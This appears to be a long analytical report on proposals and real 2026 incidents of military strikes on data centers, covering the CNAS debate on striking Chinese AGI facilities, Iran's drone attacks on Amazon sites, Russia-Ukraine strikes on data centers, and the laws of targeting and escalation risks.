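The summary on CNAS's website probably explains the confusion, since it recommends only an exercise "to test when and how the United States might intervene". The full report does include the option of strikes. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes's sentence that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes was therefore asking the government to study strikes as one option, not recommending that it carry them out.

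Stokes also warned that bombing would cross a major threshold that the United States and China had never crossed. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, on the French site Developpez, quotes the report as calling bombing the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. By contrast, Stokes thought cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. That is plausible for an attack on an ordinary training site, but much less so if the intruders also disabled a missile-warning system.

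At the online event on September 3, Stokes said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. They would need to know what else was in the building as well as how close the model was to AGI. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that attacking Chinese data centers over how China might use them in the future would be extremely reckless.

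The report itself contains good reasons for caution. Stokes writes that neither country would automatically gain geopolitical dominance by building AGI, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power, and might fail. AGI might also emerge too gradually for anyone to notice when it arrived. Stokes adds that AGI is not the guiding goal for Chinese developers that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. If Stokes is right, an American president who ordered a strike could start a war to prevent an advantage that China might never have gained.

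Most of the report's recommendations are less drastic, such as tracking the resources that could produce AGI, preparing to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with China. In an article in CNAS's *Sharper* (2026), Stokes and Daniel Remler urged President Trump to talk to Xi Jinping about military AI, partly to prevent accidents.

### When to strike

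An attack on AI infrastructure becomes more escalatory as the victim's armed forces come to rely on the AI, which complicates any plan to stop AGI by force. China.com's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) reports that Stokes's options included strikes on data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI, and preventive strikes before China had developed one. A preventive strike would come while the armed forces depended less on the new system, but the attacker would have weaker evidence that the system was dangerous, or that it would ever work. After a few months in service the evidence would be much better, but by then Chinese commanders might be using the system every day, and copies might be running in places the attacker didn't know about.

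Training and military use may overlap, because the armed forces can use a company's current model while the company trains the next one. Even an early strike on a campus that did both could interrupt a service the military uses.

### Chinese reactions

The China.com article, from the news site Guancha, acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision. But it accused Stokes of poisoning the atmosphere and said that competition in technology was no reason to declare war. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, attributed the proposal to American anxiety, according to 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026). WinFuture reported that Chinese state media had equated the idea with terrorism.

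The most detailed response came from Hu Xijin, a retired editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*, who said he was writing as a private citizen. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标*, Hu (2026) argued that China should treat an attack on its data centers as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific and against targets in the United States. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads ready for use as soon as possible.

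Hu said he did not want a war and that a firm threat would help prevent one. He thought the United States might attack if it expected China not to respond in kind. His threat is meant to deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on. Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that attacks would stay limited if governments discussed them openly in advance, but Hu read about one such proposal and responded with a plan to bomb the American homeland. His view is not government policy, but it is a reason to doubt that Chinese leaders would accept an attack on a data center as limited.

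Hu's plan would also create a new risk that the United States would mistake a conventional attack for a nuclear one. He suggested hitting the country with intercontinental ballistic missiles carrying conventional warheads, at a cost of a few hundred million yuan each. American satellites could not distinguish these from nuclear missiles, and the president would have only minutes to decide whether to believe a Chinese assurance that they were not nuclear.

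## March 2026: Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers and the law of targeting

Iran attacked commercial data centers almost six months before Stokes raised the possibility of bombing Chinese ones. The United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and Iran responded by firing hundreds of drones and missiles at neighboring states. On March 1, its Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed close to a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and damaged it.

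Whether such an attack is legal depends mostly on what the computers were doing, which outsiders rarely know.

### The damage

Amazon at first said only that "objects" had struck a data center in the UAE at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time and caused a fire, 404 Media reported. That was late afternoon in the UAE. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* puts the attacks before sunrise, perhaps because someone mistook Pacific time for local time. The trouble in Bahrain began the next morning, local time, judging by Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026).

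By March 3 Amazon had confirmed that drones "directly struck" the two UAE sites, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The drones damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. Three large UAE banks reported outages. The payment companies Hubpay and Alaan also reported outages, and the ride-hailing and food-delivery app Careem went down, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*.

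In April Amazon lost a second availability zone in its Bahrain cloud region, which took the whole region offline. At the end of the month, Amazon expected repairs to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*.

On September 15 Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports Amazon's explanation that the damage in Bahrain had spread across more zones than the region was designed to withstand. Most customers had already restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy, according to a statement quoted in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

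### Iran's reasons

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran also claimed the US military used the sites for intelligence analysis and war simulations.

No public evidence shows that these sites hosted American military work. The Intercept (2026) could not establish whether they did, or whether the attacks hindered any army. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also found no public information on whether the sites hosted such work. Pentagon rules keep most military data inside the United States, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

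RUSI, a British defense institute, thinks Iran hit the UAE sites deliberately but very probably didn't know whether the American or Israeli armed forces used them. It suggests Iran wanted to hurt Gulf states that had courted technology companies, send a message to supporters of the US military, and disrupt daily life. Iran could have achieved all of this even if the sites had held only civilian data.

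In response, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5. A week later, Desmarais (2026) reported that Tasnim, an Iranian news agency with ties to the Revolutionary Guards, had listed about 30 places in the Middle East as "enemy technology infrastructure". Russia had threatened commercial satellites in similar terms in 2022.

On March 31, the Guards named 18 companies as targets, called American technology and AI firms "the primary element in designing and tracking assassination targets", and told employees to leave their workplaces. The list in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* includes Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Palantir, JPMorgan and Tesla, as well as G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. Amazon is not on that list but is on the one in The Next Web (2026), which has 19 names. About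 a month after the Amazon strikes, another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai, according to the Modern War Institute.

### What makes a building a military objective

The law of armed conflict governs how states fight, regardless of who started the war. It applied here because Iran's bombardment began an armed conflict with the UAE and with Bahrain. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined the 1977 treaty that sets out the main targeting rules, but customary law binds them to much the same rules.

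Under those rules every object is either a military objective or a civilian object. Lawyers often talk about "dual-use" objects, but the law has no such category. A military objective has to pass both parts of a test:

1. It contributes effectively to military action through its nature, its location, its use or its purpose.
2. Destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

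"Use" means what the armed forces do with the object now, and "purpose" means what they intend to do with it later. According to Just Security, the threshold for an effective contribution is fairly low. A data center that processes military intelligence would meet it, but one that only stores personnel files on park rangers would not. The second part is more demanding. The advantage may come later, but it must be concrete, so a commander's hope that a strike will help is not enough.

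An attacker has to apply this test to each building, so the Guards' list of companies has no legal force. A later Just Security article points out that calling an installation "critical" or "essential" also has no effect on whether an enemy may attack it.

An attacker in doubt must treat an object as civilian. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, revised on this point in 2023, commanders should presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. But Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* quotes a passage that lets them attack despite "some doubt". The acceptable amount of doubt depends partly on the target's value and on how many civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong. An attacker should therefore need good intelligence before hitting a building that three banks rely on.

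Iran's stated reason for the strikes weakens its legal case, because an attacker must identify a military objective before attacking and can't bomb a building to find out what it is used for. If state television reported the motive correctly, Iran came close to admitting that it didn't know what the data centers were used for when it struck them.

Legal scholars Moffett and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, call the Iranian attacks likely war crimes. Just Security concludes more cautiously that the attacks were illegal if the sites did no military work and were not almost certain to do any in future, but that too little information is public to tell whether this was the case. The harsher judgment seems better for now, because Iran was responsible for identifying the target and has published nothing to show that it did.

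Even evidence of military use might not clear Iran. Mark Lattimer, who runs a civilian-rights organization, explains in Articles of War's *Dual-Use Objects and Dual-Purpose Attacks* (2026) that the International Criminal Court has treated attacks on civilians as crimes even when they also had a legitimate military target. If Iran meant to frighten the public or cut people off from their banks, the presence of a military server in the data centers would not necessarily excuse the strikes.

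### The test applied to three sites

Suppose a data center runs targeting software for the army of a country at war. Because the site is in military use, it is a military objective if destroying it would give the enemy a definite advantage by slowing the army's operations. This is true even if the army uses only a few of the site's chips. The enemy may then attack it, subject to the rules on civilian harm.

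Suppose a data center was used last year to train a model that the army now runs elsewhere. Just Security says past training is not enough to make the site a military objective, which makes sense because the army's copy would keep working after an attack on the site. The answer could change if the site were being used to train the next version for the army, since "purpose" in the legal definition of a military objective covers planned military use.

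An attacker would normally struggle to prove such a plan, but an enemy's lawyers could quote the Pentagon AI chief's statement in the Southaven case about the armed forces' need for new versions of Grok. They would still have to explain what definite advantage their side would gain from the loss of a model not due for months, given that the Pentagon had recently replaced most of its use of Claude with competitors' products.

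A third company holds a defense contract, but its data center does no military work. Just Security considers the contract irrelevant because the data center itself must serve the armed forces to be a lawful target. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu, who teach law at West Point, take a broader view in Articles of War's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026). They think a contract that provides for military use of the equipment can be enough to show what an adversary intends.

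Under either view in this disagreement, a data center should stay protected if its owner has only a general defense contract. The Pentagon's main cloud contract covers Amazon as a company and would not show that the armed forces planned to use a particular building in Dubai. A contract that reserved 5,000 chips in one hall for the Air Force would be much better evidence of such a plan.

The greater risk comes from a loose reading of "purpose". The Pentagon's manual defines it as "intended or possible use in the future", and almost any large data center could do military work. Alcala and Nasu also suggest that servers with exceptional computing power might qualify as military objectives because of what they could do for an army. On that reading, a frontier training cluster with no military customers could become a target. Their example is El Capitan, but it already simulates nuclear weapons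 for the government, so it lends little support to attacking a private machine that doesn't. They also caution against presuming that any data center is a lawful target.

American practice has encouraged broad readings of the law of targeting. In the *Yale Law Journal*, Hathaway, Khan and Revkin note that most accounts of dual-use targeting start with the 1991 Gulf War, when the US-led coalition bombed Iraq's power system and bridges. The United States may now regret encouraging such readings, because it has about 45% of the world's more than 12,000 data centers, according to Moffett and Travers.

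### Military and civilian servers in one building

Even when the target is a military objective, the attacker must follow two more rules. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires the attacker to take all feasible steps to avoid or reduce that harm, for example by using a smaller weapon.

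Both rules protect only civilians and civilian objects, so whether they cover civilian servers in a building that the army also uses depends on the servers' legal status. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective and do not count damage to its civilian parts. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also regards the building as a military objective, but wants attackers to count the harm to the civilian parts.

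Suppose one room in a three-story data center processes drone video for an army, and the other rooms hold hospital and bank records. A missile would probably burn the whole building.

| Expected harm | US and Israeli view | Red Cross view |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the civilian servers | Does not count | Counts |
| Deaths among staff, or damage to the building next door | Counts | Counts |
| Deaths of patients whose hospital loses its systems | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
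| Customers unable to reach their bank accounts | Does not count unless it leads to physical harm | Does not count unless it leads to physical harm |

If the army could move its video elsewhere within an hour, the attacker would gain very little. On the Red Cross view, the loss of two and a half floors of civilian servers could easily be excessive, which would make the attack illegal. On the American and Israeli view, the attack could be legal if the building were empty at night and no patients were likely to die. If the room controlled air defenses for the whole country, the attack would probably be legal on either view.

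Under the Red Cross view, an attacker would also have to use hacking instead of a missile if hacking could cut off the army's access without giving up any military advantage.

In *Targeting Dual-Use Structures* (Articles of War, 2021), Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war, criticizes both positions. The American view can leave a large civilian building unprotected because of one minor military use. The Red Cross view is hard to reconcile with the text, which counts damage only to civilian objects, and it could reward armies for moving into big civilian buildings. Schmitt proposes treating the parts of a building as separate objects whenever the attacker can find and hit the military part alone. That would help if the army had its own wing of a data center, but not if its computing work moved from rack to rack. Schmitt knew of no state that had adopted the idea.

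According to Schmitt, Israel's armed forces do count damage to civilian belongings inside a building, such as furniture. Just Security treats servers as part of the building because they are usually fixed in place and networked, so on its view a bank's rented server would not be one of those belongings.

Moffett and Travers would restrict attackers more tightly. They argue that bombing a shared data center may be indiscriminate because a missile cannot hit only the military servers. They rely partly on guidance for cyberattacks, where the attacker often can target only those servers. The United States and Israel would presumably answer that the target is the building itself, which a missile can hit.

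Buildings that stand apart are separate objects, even if a covered walkway joins them. In the opening case, the warning hall would be a military objective in wartime, but that would not make the training halls on the same campus military objectives. An attacker who wanted to stop the model would need a separate justification for hitting the training halls.

A shared power plant is different because the whole plant serves both military and civilian customers. Opinio Juris' *Proportionality and Civilian Use of a Military Objective* (2021) uses such a plant as its classic example. The plants that the Army wants companies to build on its bases could therefore become military objectives, and destroying them would also shut down the commercial chips they power.

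Amazon's September announcement is relevant to another unsettled question, whether data is an "object". If it is, an attacker may have to count the permanent loss of customers' files as damage. Otherwise, the proportionality rule covers only the physical consequences of losing them. Attackers have to consider only the effects they can foresee, and cloud companies don't publish what each building hosts, so Iran could hardly have predicted which services would fail.

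Data center staff are civilians, so their expected deaths count in judging whether an attack is proportionate. They lose protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. On the Red Cross's interpretation, which Hickey and colleagues summarize, an act qualifies if it is likely to harm one side's forces or protected people and property, causes that harm directly, and is designed to help the other side. A technician replacing a failed disk would probably not meet this test, but an engineer adjusting a targeting model during a battle might.

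### How backups reduce the advantage

Destroying data is less useful to an attacker if a copy exists in another city, but lawyers disagree about how this affects the legality of a strike. According to Just Security, the attacker still gains a definite advantage, though a small one that can justify little civilian harm. Alcala and Nasu think that copies elsewhere may remove the advantage altogether, in which case the building is no longer a lawful target. UNIDIR says that the assessment of military advantage must ignore any backups.

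UNIDIR gives no reason for this, and it fits poorly with a test that refers to the circumstances at the time, which surely include whether the enemy can carry on without the building.

Spare computing power matters as much as spare copies. Suppose an army runs a service in three zones, each able to carry half the load. Losing one zone leaves the army with all the capacity it needs, losing a second leaves half, and losing the third leaves none. An attack on the first zone might fail the test even though an identical attack on the last one would pass easily. Similarly, Amazon's whole Bahrain region went offline only after it lost a second zone.

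The attacker usually can't see any of this. RUSI notes that cloud companies can move work between regions almost seamlessly, so the military work may have been moved by the time the missile hits. Once an army stops using a building and shows no sign of returning, the building becomes a civilian object again.

### The defender's duty to separate

Armed forces that use a data center must also take all feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control from the effects of attacks. Even if they fail to do so, the attacker must still follow the rules on proportionality and precautions.

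The surest way to comply is to keep military work out of commercial data centers. South Korea built a separate center for its defense data, and Just Security notes that a North Korean attack on that center in 2017 did not affect civilian services. An army that needs a cloud company's technology can ask for separate buildings, or for the portable data centers that Amazon supplies to the Pentagon. If it has to share a building, it can at least avoid one that also serves hospitals or banks.

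Moffett and Travers argue that states must physically separate military from civilian data, just as they must keep munitions factories out of residential districts. UNIDIR leaves open whether the duty goes that far. Hickey and colleagues, lawyers at Mayer Brown, say that many technology companies can't currently do this. These companies often keep military and civilian data on the same machines, separated only by software, and a government that buys an ordinary commercial product may get no separation before the data reaches its own users.

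That may excuse a company that sells office software to an army, but it is a weaker excuse for a government that runs targeting software on shared machines, since the United States already keeps its secret work on separate ones. Cost and delay count in deciding what is feasible, but an army that could have paid for its own data hall and chose not to will find it hard to argue it had no alternative.

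Alcala and Nasu say that a data center's location is unlikely to make its buildings military objectives unless the site already has military significance, as a base does. A data center on land leased at Fort Bragg might therefore have less legal protection than one in a nearby industrial park.

Marking civilian sites could help a little. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a secure marker that software can read, to show that a computer system belongs to a hospital or another protected organization. A hacker who wanted to obey the law could check for it. It would do little to help a drone crew, and it isn't designed for a data center that serves both a hospital and an army.

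### Lawful attacks that could still escalate

None of these rules requires an attacker to consider whether the victim might mistake the attack for a strike on its nuclear forces. The proportionality rule covers harm to civilians, but a commander's legal adviser would be unlikely to count the millions of deaths in a nuclear war set off by bombing a warning center. Although one could argue that those deaths would be foreseeable, the prevailing view excludes effects that are too remote, and these would depend on the victim's own decision to use nuclear weapons.

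The more dangerous target can even be the easier one to justify legally. In wartime, a data center hall that processes missile warnings is a military objective, unlike one that trains a chatbot for the public. A state that wanted to hurt its enemy's computing industry and stay within the law would therefore have a much better case for bombing the hall that processes missile warnings.

The duty to use less destructive means may require an attacker to use a cyber operation instead of a missile, sparing the bank's servers. But if the same network carried missile warnings, Acton's work suggests that the victim might find the intrusion harder to interpret than an explosion.

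Cloud computing could also spread a war to other countries. UNIDIR points out that a company may run an army's software in a neutral country, which gives the enemy a reason to strike there. In a war between nuclear powers, that country might be an ally of one of them.

The duty to separate clearly reduces both dangers. If the warning hall stood 50 miles from the nearest commercial data center, an attack on the data center would be less likely to kill warning officers, and their government would have less reason to think the attacker was trying to disable its warning system.

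### Attacks in peacetime

All of this assumes that a war has begun. Stokes and the supporters of MAIM focus mainly on a peacetime strike on a rival's AI project, which raises the separate question of whether the attacker may use force at all. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force against another state. The main exceptions are force authorized by the Security Council and self-defense under Article 51 against an armed attack.

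Training a model is not an armed attack. Many governments accept that a state may act first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer would extend this to a weapon a rival might someday develop. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from building nuclear weapons, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A state that bombed a data center to stop a model from being trained would find the attack even harder to justify, because nobody could be sure what the model would be able to do.

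The answers to the two questions are independent. A state could hit a clear military objective, kill no civilians and still have broken the Charter by starting the war. The targeting rules would bind it as soon as it attacked, and a campus that had trained only commercial models would probably be a civilian object. An attacker that waited until its rival's army depended on the campus would have a better legal argument for hitting it, but the attack would also be more escalatory.

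## September to November 2026: Russia and Ukraine strike each other's data centers

Six weeks after Stokes's report discussed bombing Chinese data centers, Ukrainian drones set fire to a Russian data center that housed AI supercomputers. It belonged to Yandex, often called Russia's Google, and two more Yandex sites burned over the next three days. Ukraine was retaliating for two weeks of Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, not trying to stop a dangerous AI model.

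### Russia's attacks in September

Russian forces damaged data centers in Kyiv on three consecutive days from September 23, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). The first day's strikes disrupted internet service for about 100,000 households. The next day Russia destroyed a site that held equipment for the hosting company MiroHost. Datagroup, a telecom company hit on September 25, kept its services running from backup sites. Another company, Cosmonova, had to shut down its data center, which interrupted several television channels. By October 8 Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies.

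Russia's defense ministry gave different military reasons for the attacks on consecutive days. On September 26 it said that the data centers processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian armed forces, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). The next day it said that two sites in Kyiv, run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar, had given Ukrainian troops high-speed internet, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). The ministry also posted a picture of a drone with the caption "Digital detox".

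The second reason is easier to believe. Kyivstar is a large phone company, and some soldiers surely use it. But there seems to be no public evidence that any of these sites processed intelligence, which is very different from selling soldiers internet access. Oleksandr Fedienko, who heads a Ukrainian parliamentary subcommittee on cybersecurity, said the authorities had seen no damage to military communications, though Ukrainian officials would be unlikely to disclose such damage. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought Russia mainly wanted to hurt Ukraine's economy because Russian offensives that year had failed.

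### Ukraine's attacks in October

October 8 is the better date for the first Ukrainian strike, which hit Yandex overnight. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) cites NASA fire maps on which the blaze appeared shortly after 2 a.m. that day. OSW's *Centra danych w Rosji* (2026), from a Polish research institute, dates the attacks on Yandex from October 7.

| Date | Site | What it held | What the owner said afterwards |
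|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Yandex, Sasovo | Two of the company's three supercomputers | All work had stopped |
| October 9 | Yandex, Kaluga | The company's largest data center, designed for 63 megawatts | Several modules were out of service |
| October 11 | Yandex, Vladimir | The third supercomputer | All work had stopped |
| October 14 | Sberbank, Balakovo | A data center and AI hub for Russia's biggest bank | Its systems were working normally |
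| October 18 | A site near St. Petersburg | Servers for the social network VKontakte | Its systems were working normally |

The reassurances from Sberbank and VKontakte may be too optimistic. The Associated Press report *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (ABC News, 2026) says all three companies were reluctant to give details about the damage.

### The effect on Russian AI

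Yandex trained AI models, including YandexGPT, on its supercomputers Chervonenkis, Lyapunov and Galushkin, which it built with Nvidia's A100 chips. Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but later fell out of the top 100, partly because sanctions made it hard to update.

The science news outlet T-invariant reported that all three machines were out of service indefinitely. Yandex declined to say whether the attacks had damaged them. In *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), Meduza's reprint of T-invariant's article, four computing specialists said they were convinced that the damage was serious, though apparently none of them had inspected the machines. They thought the cooling systems, which use outside air, might have carried soot onto electronics that the flames never reached.

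The first effect the public noticed was the loss of services. On October 8, connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of its normal level, according to the monitoring group NetBlocks, cited in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* (Antoniuk, 2026). Search, navigation, ride-hailing, payments and Yandex's virtual assistant, Alisa, all had problems. About 64,000 customers had been using Yandex's cloud, so the failures spread to other companies' websites and to the courts, where some arbitration hearings were reportedly postponed. Yandex had practiced for losing one data center, but not three in four days.

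Estimates of the repair time range from months to years, partly because they cover different things. The specialists interviewed by T-invariant thought cleaning the equipment could take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips years, because such chips are hard for Russia to get. Most of the experts in the Associated Press report expected repairs to take "months, if not years". The newspaper Kommersant put full repair at up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

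By November 11 most services were working again, presumably because Yandex had moved them to undamaged sites. The company had restored access to about 97% of the affected cloud data and said the other 3% was permanently lost. Training was harder to move because Yandex had no fourth supercomputer. The strikes therefore probably disrupted the development of new models much more than the use of existing ones.

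The Moscow Times reported that the sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity. Russia was already far behind in AI before the strikes, although Mikhail Klimarev, who runs an internet freedom group, said they had put it "far behind in the AI race". The Sasovo site could draw up to 12 megawatts, about 1% of the power available to the computing hardware at the New Carlisle campus. No government seems to have feared that Yandex was close to building a superintelligence.

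The attacks are still relevant to Wildeford and Delaney's objection that a victim of sabotage could soon rebuild. A country that can't buy advanced chips may take much longer to recover than one that can. The United States might therefore expect an attack on a Chinese data center to cause a long delay, which would make attacking more tempting.

### Ukraine's reasons

President Zelensky described the strikes as retaliation. "We hit back. I can't give you all the details," he told journalists on October 8, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). Kanchwala's *Russian AI Giant Yandex Hit By Second Drone Strike In Two Days* (2026) reports that he also said Ukraine always responds "in mirror-like fashion".

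Zelensky did not mention AI in these remarks. Fire Point, the Ukrainian company that makes the drones, said they had disabled several modules at Kaluga and pointed out that the site was Yandex's largest data center. The idea that Ukraine had attacked Russian AI came mostly from journalists and outside experts. They were right that the strikes affected Russian AI, but Ukraine would have had good reason to hit Yandex even if the company had never trained a model. *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the strikes as part of a wider campaign against infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses need. Ukraine had already hit oil refineries and the warehouses of two online retailers.

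### Whether the Russian sites did military work

No public evidence shows that the Yandex, Sberbank or VKontakte sites did military computing. Yandex seems willing to help the armed forces in other ways. The Insider reported in August that the company had covered a missile position near St. Petersburg with a fake forest on its satellite maps, but this isn't evidence of what its servers in Sasovo were doing.

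The Sasovo data center is linked to the arms industry through the Sasta machine-tool plant next door. It has occupied former Sasta premises since 2014. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Fire erupts at Russia's Sasta plant and Yandex data center* (2026) says that the plant supplies Russia's defense industry and is under sanctions from the European Union, Britain and other governments. Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026) reported on the day of the strike that the intended target was unclear.

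Ukraine's next four strikes suggest that it had meant to hit the data center. Before those strikes, a Russian official could reasonably have believed that Ukraine was aiming at the plant and had burned the supercomputers by accident. The same problem arises in the opening case, where the shared site contains a missile-warning hall instead of a plant. A victim may need to see several attacks before it can tell which part of a shared site the attacker wanted to destroy, but it might respond sooner if the site helped to detect missiles.

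In legal terms, the plant's work for the arms industry would not by itself make a separate data center a military objective.

### Russia's response

On October 10, after the first two strikes on Yandex, Russia hit an Odesa data center of the internet provider Tenet and a Kyiv facility of the bank UkrSibbank. These attacks look like retaliation in kind, but Russia had already been hitting such sites for more than two weeks and might have attacked these two anyway.

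The Kremlin was slow to comment. Its spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said on October 13 that the government was discussing the attacks. President Putin held a meeting on cybersecurity the next day. In the part open to the press, he asked for proposals to improve digital security but did not mention the burned data centers.

Putin first publicly mentioned attacks on data centers at a business forum on October 15. He said that the Ukrainians "shouldn't have started it", that Russia had begun to respond, and that the Ukrainians were now "squealing" about energy sites, data centers and other facilities. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) notes that he could have meant either Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers or Russia's strikes on Ukrainian ones. The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) takes him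 to mean that Russia was retaliating for strikes on its own data centers, and quotes him as saying that the Ukrainians should have "thought carefully about the consequences".

If Putin was talking only about data centers, he had the order wrong, because Russia attacked them first. He may have meant the whole exchange of strikes on the two economies, since he was answering a question about warehouses. He discussed data centers together with warehouses and energy sites, not with Russia's nuclear forces.

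There seems to be no public record of a nuclear threat over these strikes, or of any official saying that they met the conditions in Russia's nuclear doctrine. Officials could have invoked the doctrine's clause on joint attacks, but an outage of search and taxi apps is far less serious than the critical threat to the country that the doctrine requires.

Russia had another chance to link the attacks to its nuclear forces. On October 9, the day of the Kaluga strike, Ukraine's General Staff announced that its forces had hit a research institute for missile launch complexes and a center for eliminating intercontinental ballistic missiles. Xinhua's *Ukraine says it struck Russian data center, military-linked facilities* (2026) reported these strikes together with the one on Yandex. None of these places is known to help detect an attack or transmit launch orders, which may be why Russian leaders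 did not treat the combined strikes as a threat to their deterrent.

### Protecting the computers that were left

Most of Russia's later measures were meant to keep its computers running. On November 2 Putin ordered the owners of private data centers to reserve 10% of their capacity to support the country's IT infrastructure, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Private Data Centers to Set Aside 10% of Capacity* (2026). The order could result in more data centers doing both private and state work. If the state used some of the reserved machines for the armed forces, Ukraine would have a better legal argument for attacking the buildings, and outsiders would find it harder to tell which data centers did only commercial work.

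Later that month Putin ordered a program to build data centers in coal-mining regions, starting with Kuzbass in Siberia and Yakutia in the far northeast. CNews (2026) called them "doomsday data centers". Both regions are thousands of kilometers from Ukraine, though cheap coal power may be the main attraction. Kommersant (2026) reported that on November 26 Putin proposed public-private partnerships to build data centers quickly and connect them to existing power plants. A new site could then share a power plant with a nearby town or military base.

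Ukraine relied more on spreading its data out. It has thousands of internet providers, and it keeps some critical data on servers in allied European countries. Russia requires companies to store data inside the country, which made its losses worse. But Ukraine's arrangement is also dangerous, because Russia could destroy the data abroad only by attacking those allies, many of which belong to NATO.

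The Russian attacks continued into December, with the defense ministry reporting a strike on a data center in Dnipro on December 2 (Infox.ru, 2026). Lenta.ru's *Удары России по Украине 2 декабря* (2026) quotes the ministry as saying its targets that night, which included fuel and transport sites, served the Ukrainian armed forces. The ministry had given much the same reason in September.

### How far Russia's restraint is reassuring

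The October strikes are good evidence against the simplest version of the escalation argument, in which destroying a nuclear power's AI computers is itself likely to start a nuclear crisis. Ukraine disabled much of Yandex's AI computing, and Russia's only visible military response was more of the bombing it was already doing.

Russia had several reasons for restraint that a nuclear power might lack in another conflict. As with the attacks on Russia's warning radars and bombers, the attacker had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Russia, by then for more than four years. Nobody was hurt at Sasovo. Relations with Washington may also have mattered, because President Trump agreed that month to import Russian diesel and Putin had little to gain by accusing the United States of a joint attack.

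The strikes stopped taxi apps from working, but no link is known between these data centers and Russia's nuclear command. The strikes therefore can't show how Russian leaders would have reacted if some of their missile-warning computers had stopped working too.

Retaliation in kind would also be much more dangerous between the United States and China. Russia could answer the attacks on Yandex by bombing Odesa and Kyiv, as it had done for years. If the United States bombed a Chinese AI campus and China responded in kind, it would fire missiles at American soil, as Hu proposed.

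## 2023 to 2026: separating military work from frontier training, and proving it

An American strike on a Chinese AI campus would be less dangerous if the campus did no missile-warning work and both governments knew it. China could keep that work elsewhere on its own. Convincing the United States that it had done so would be harder, because the evidence is inside buildings that neither government wants the other to enter.

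### Four ways to keep the work apart

The best protection is to keep military computers many miles from the nearest commercial campus. A foreign satellite can confirm the distance, though not what either site is running. But the campus could give inspectors full access, because it would hold no military secrets. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests keeping AI data centers away from sensitive military facilities. The US Army, by contrast, has offered land for data centers at nine bases.

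On a shared campus, the armed forces can still have their own building, substation and cooling plant. Satellite images would show the fence and perhaps the substation, and inspectors could follow the power lines to the outside wall, but nobody would let them inside.

Overhead imagery cannot show whether military and commercial chips in the same building are separate. Inspectors inside could count the racks and trace the cables to check that nothing connected the two sets of machines, but both would still depend on the same building and power supply.

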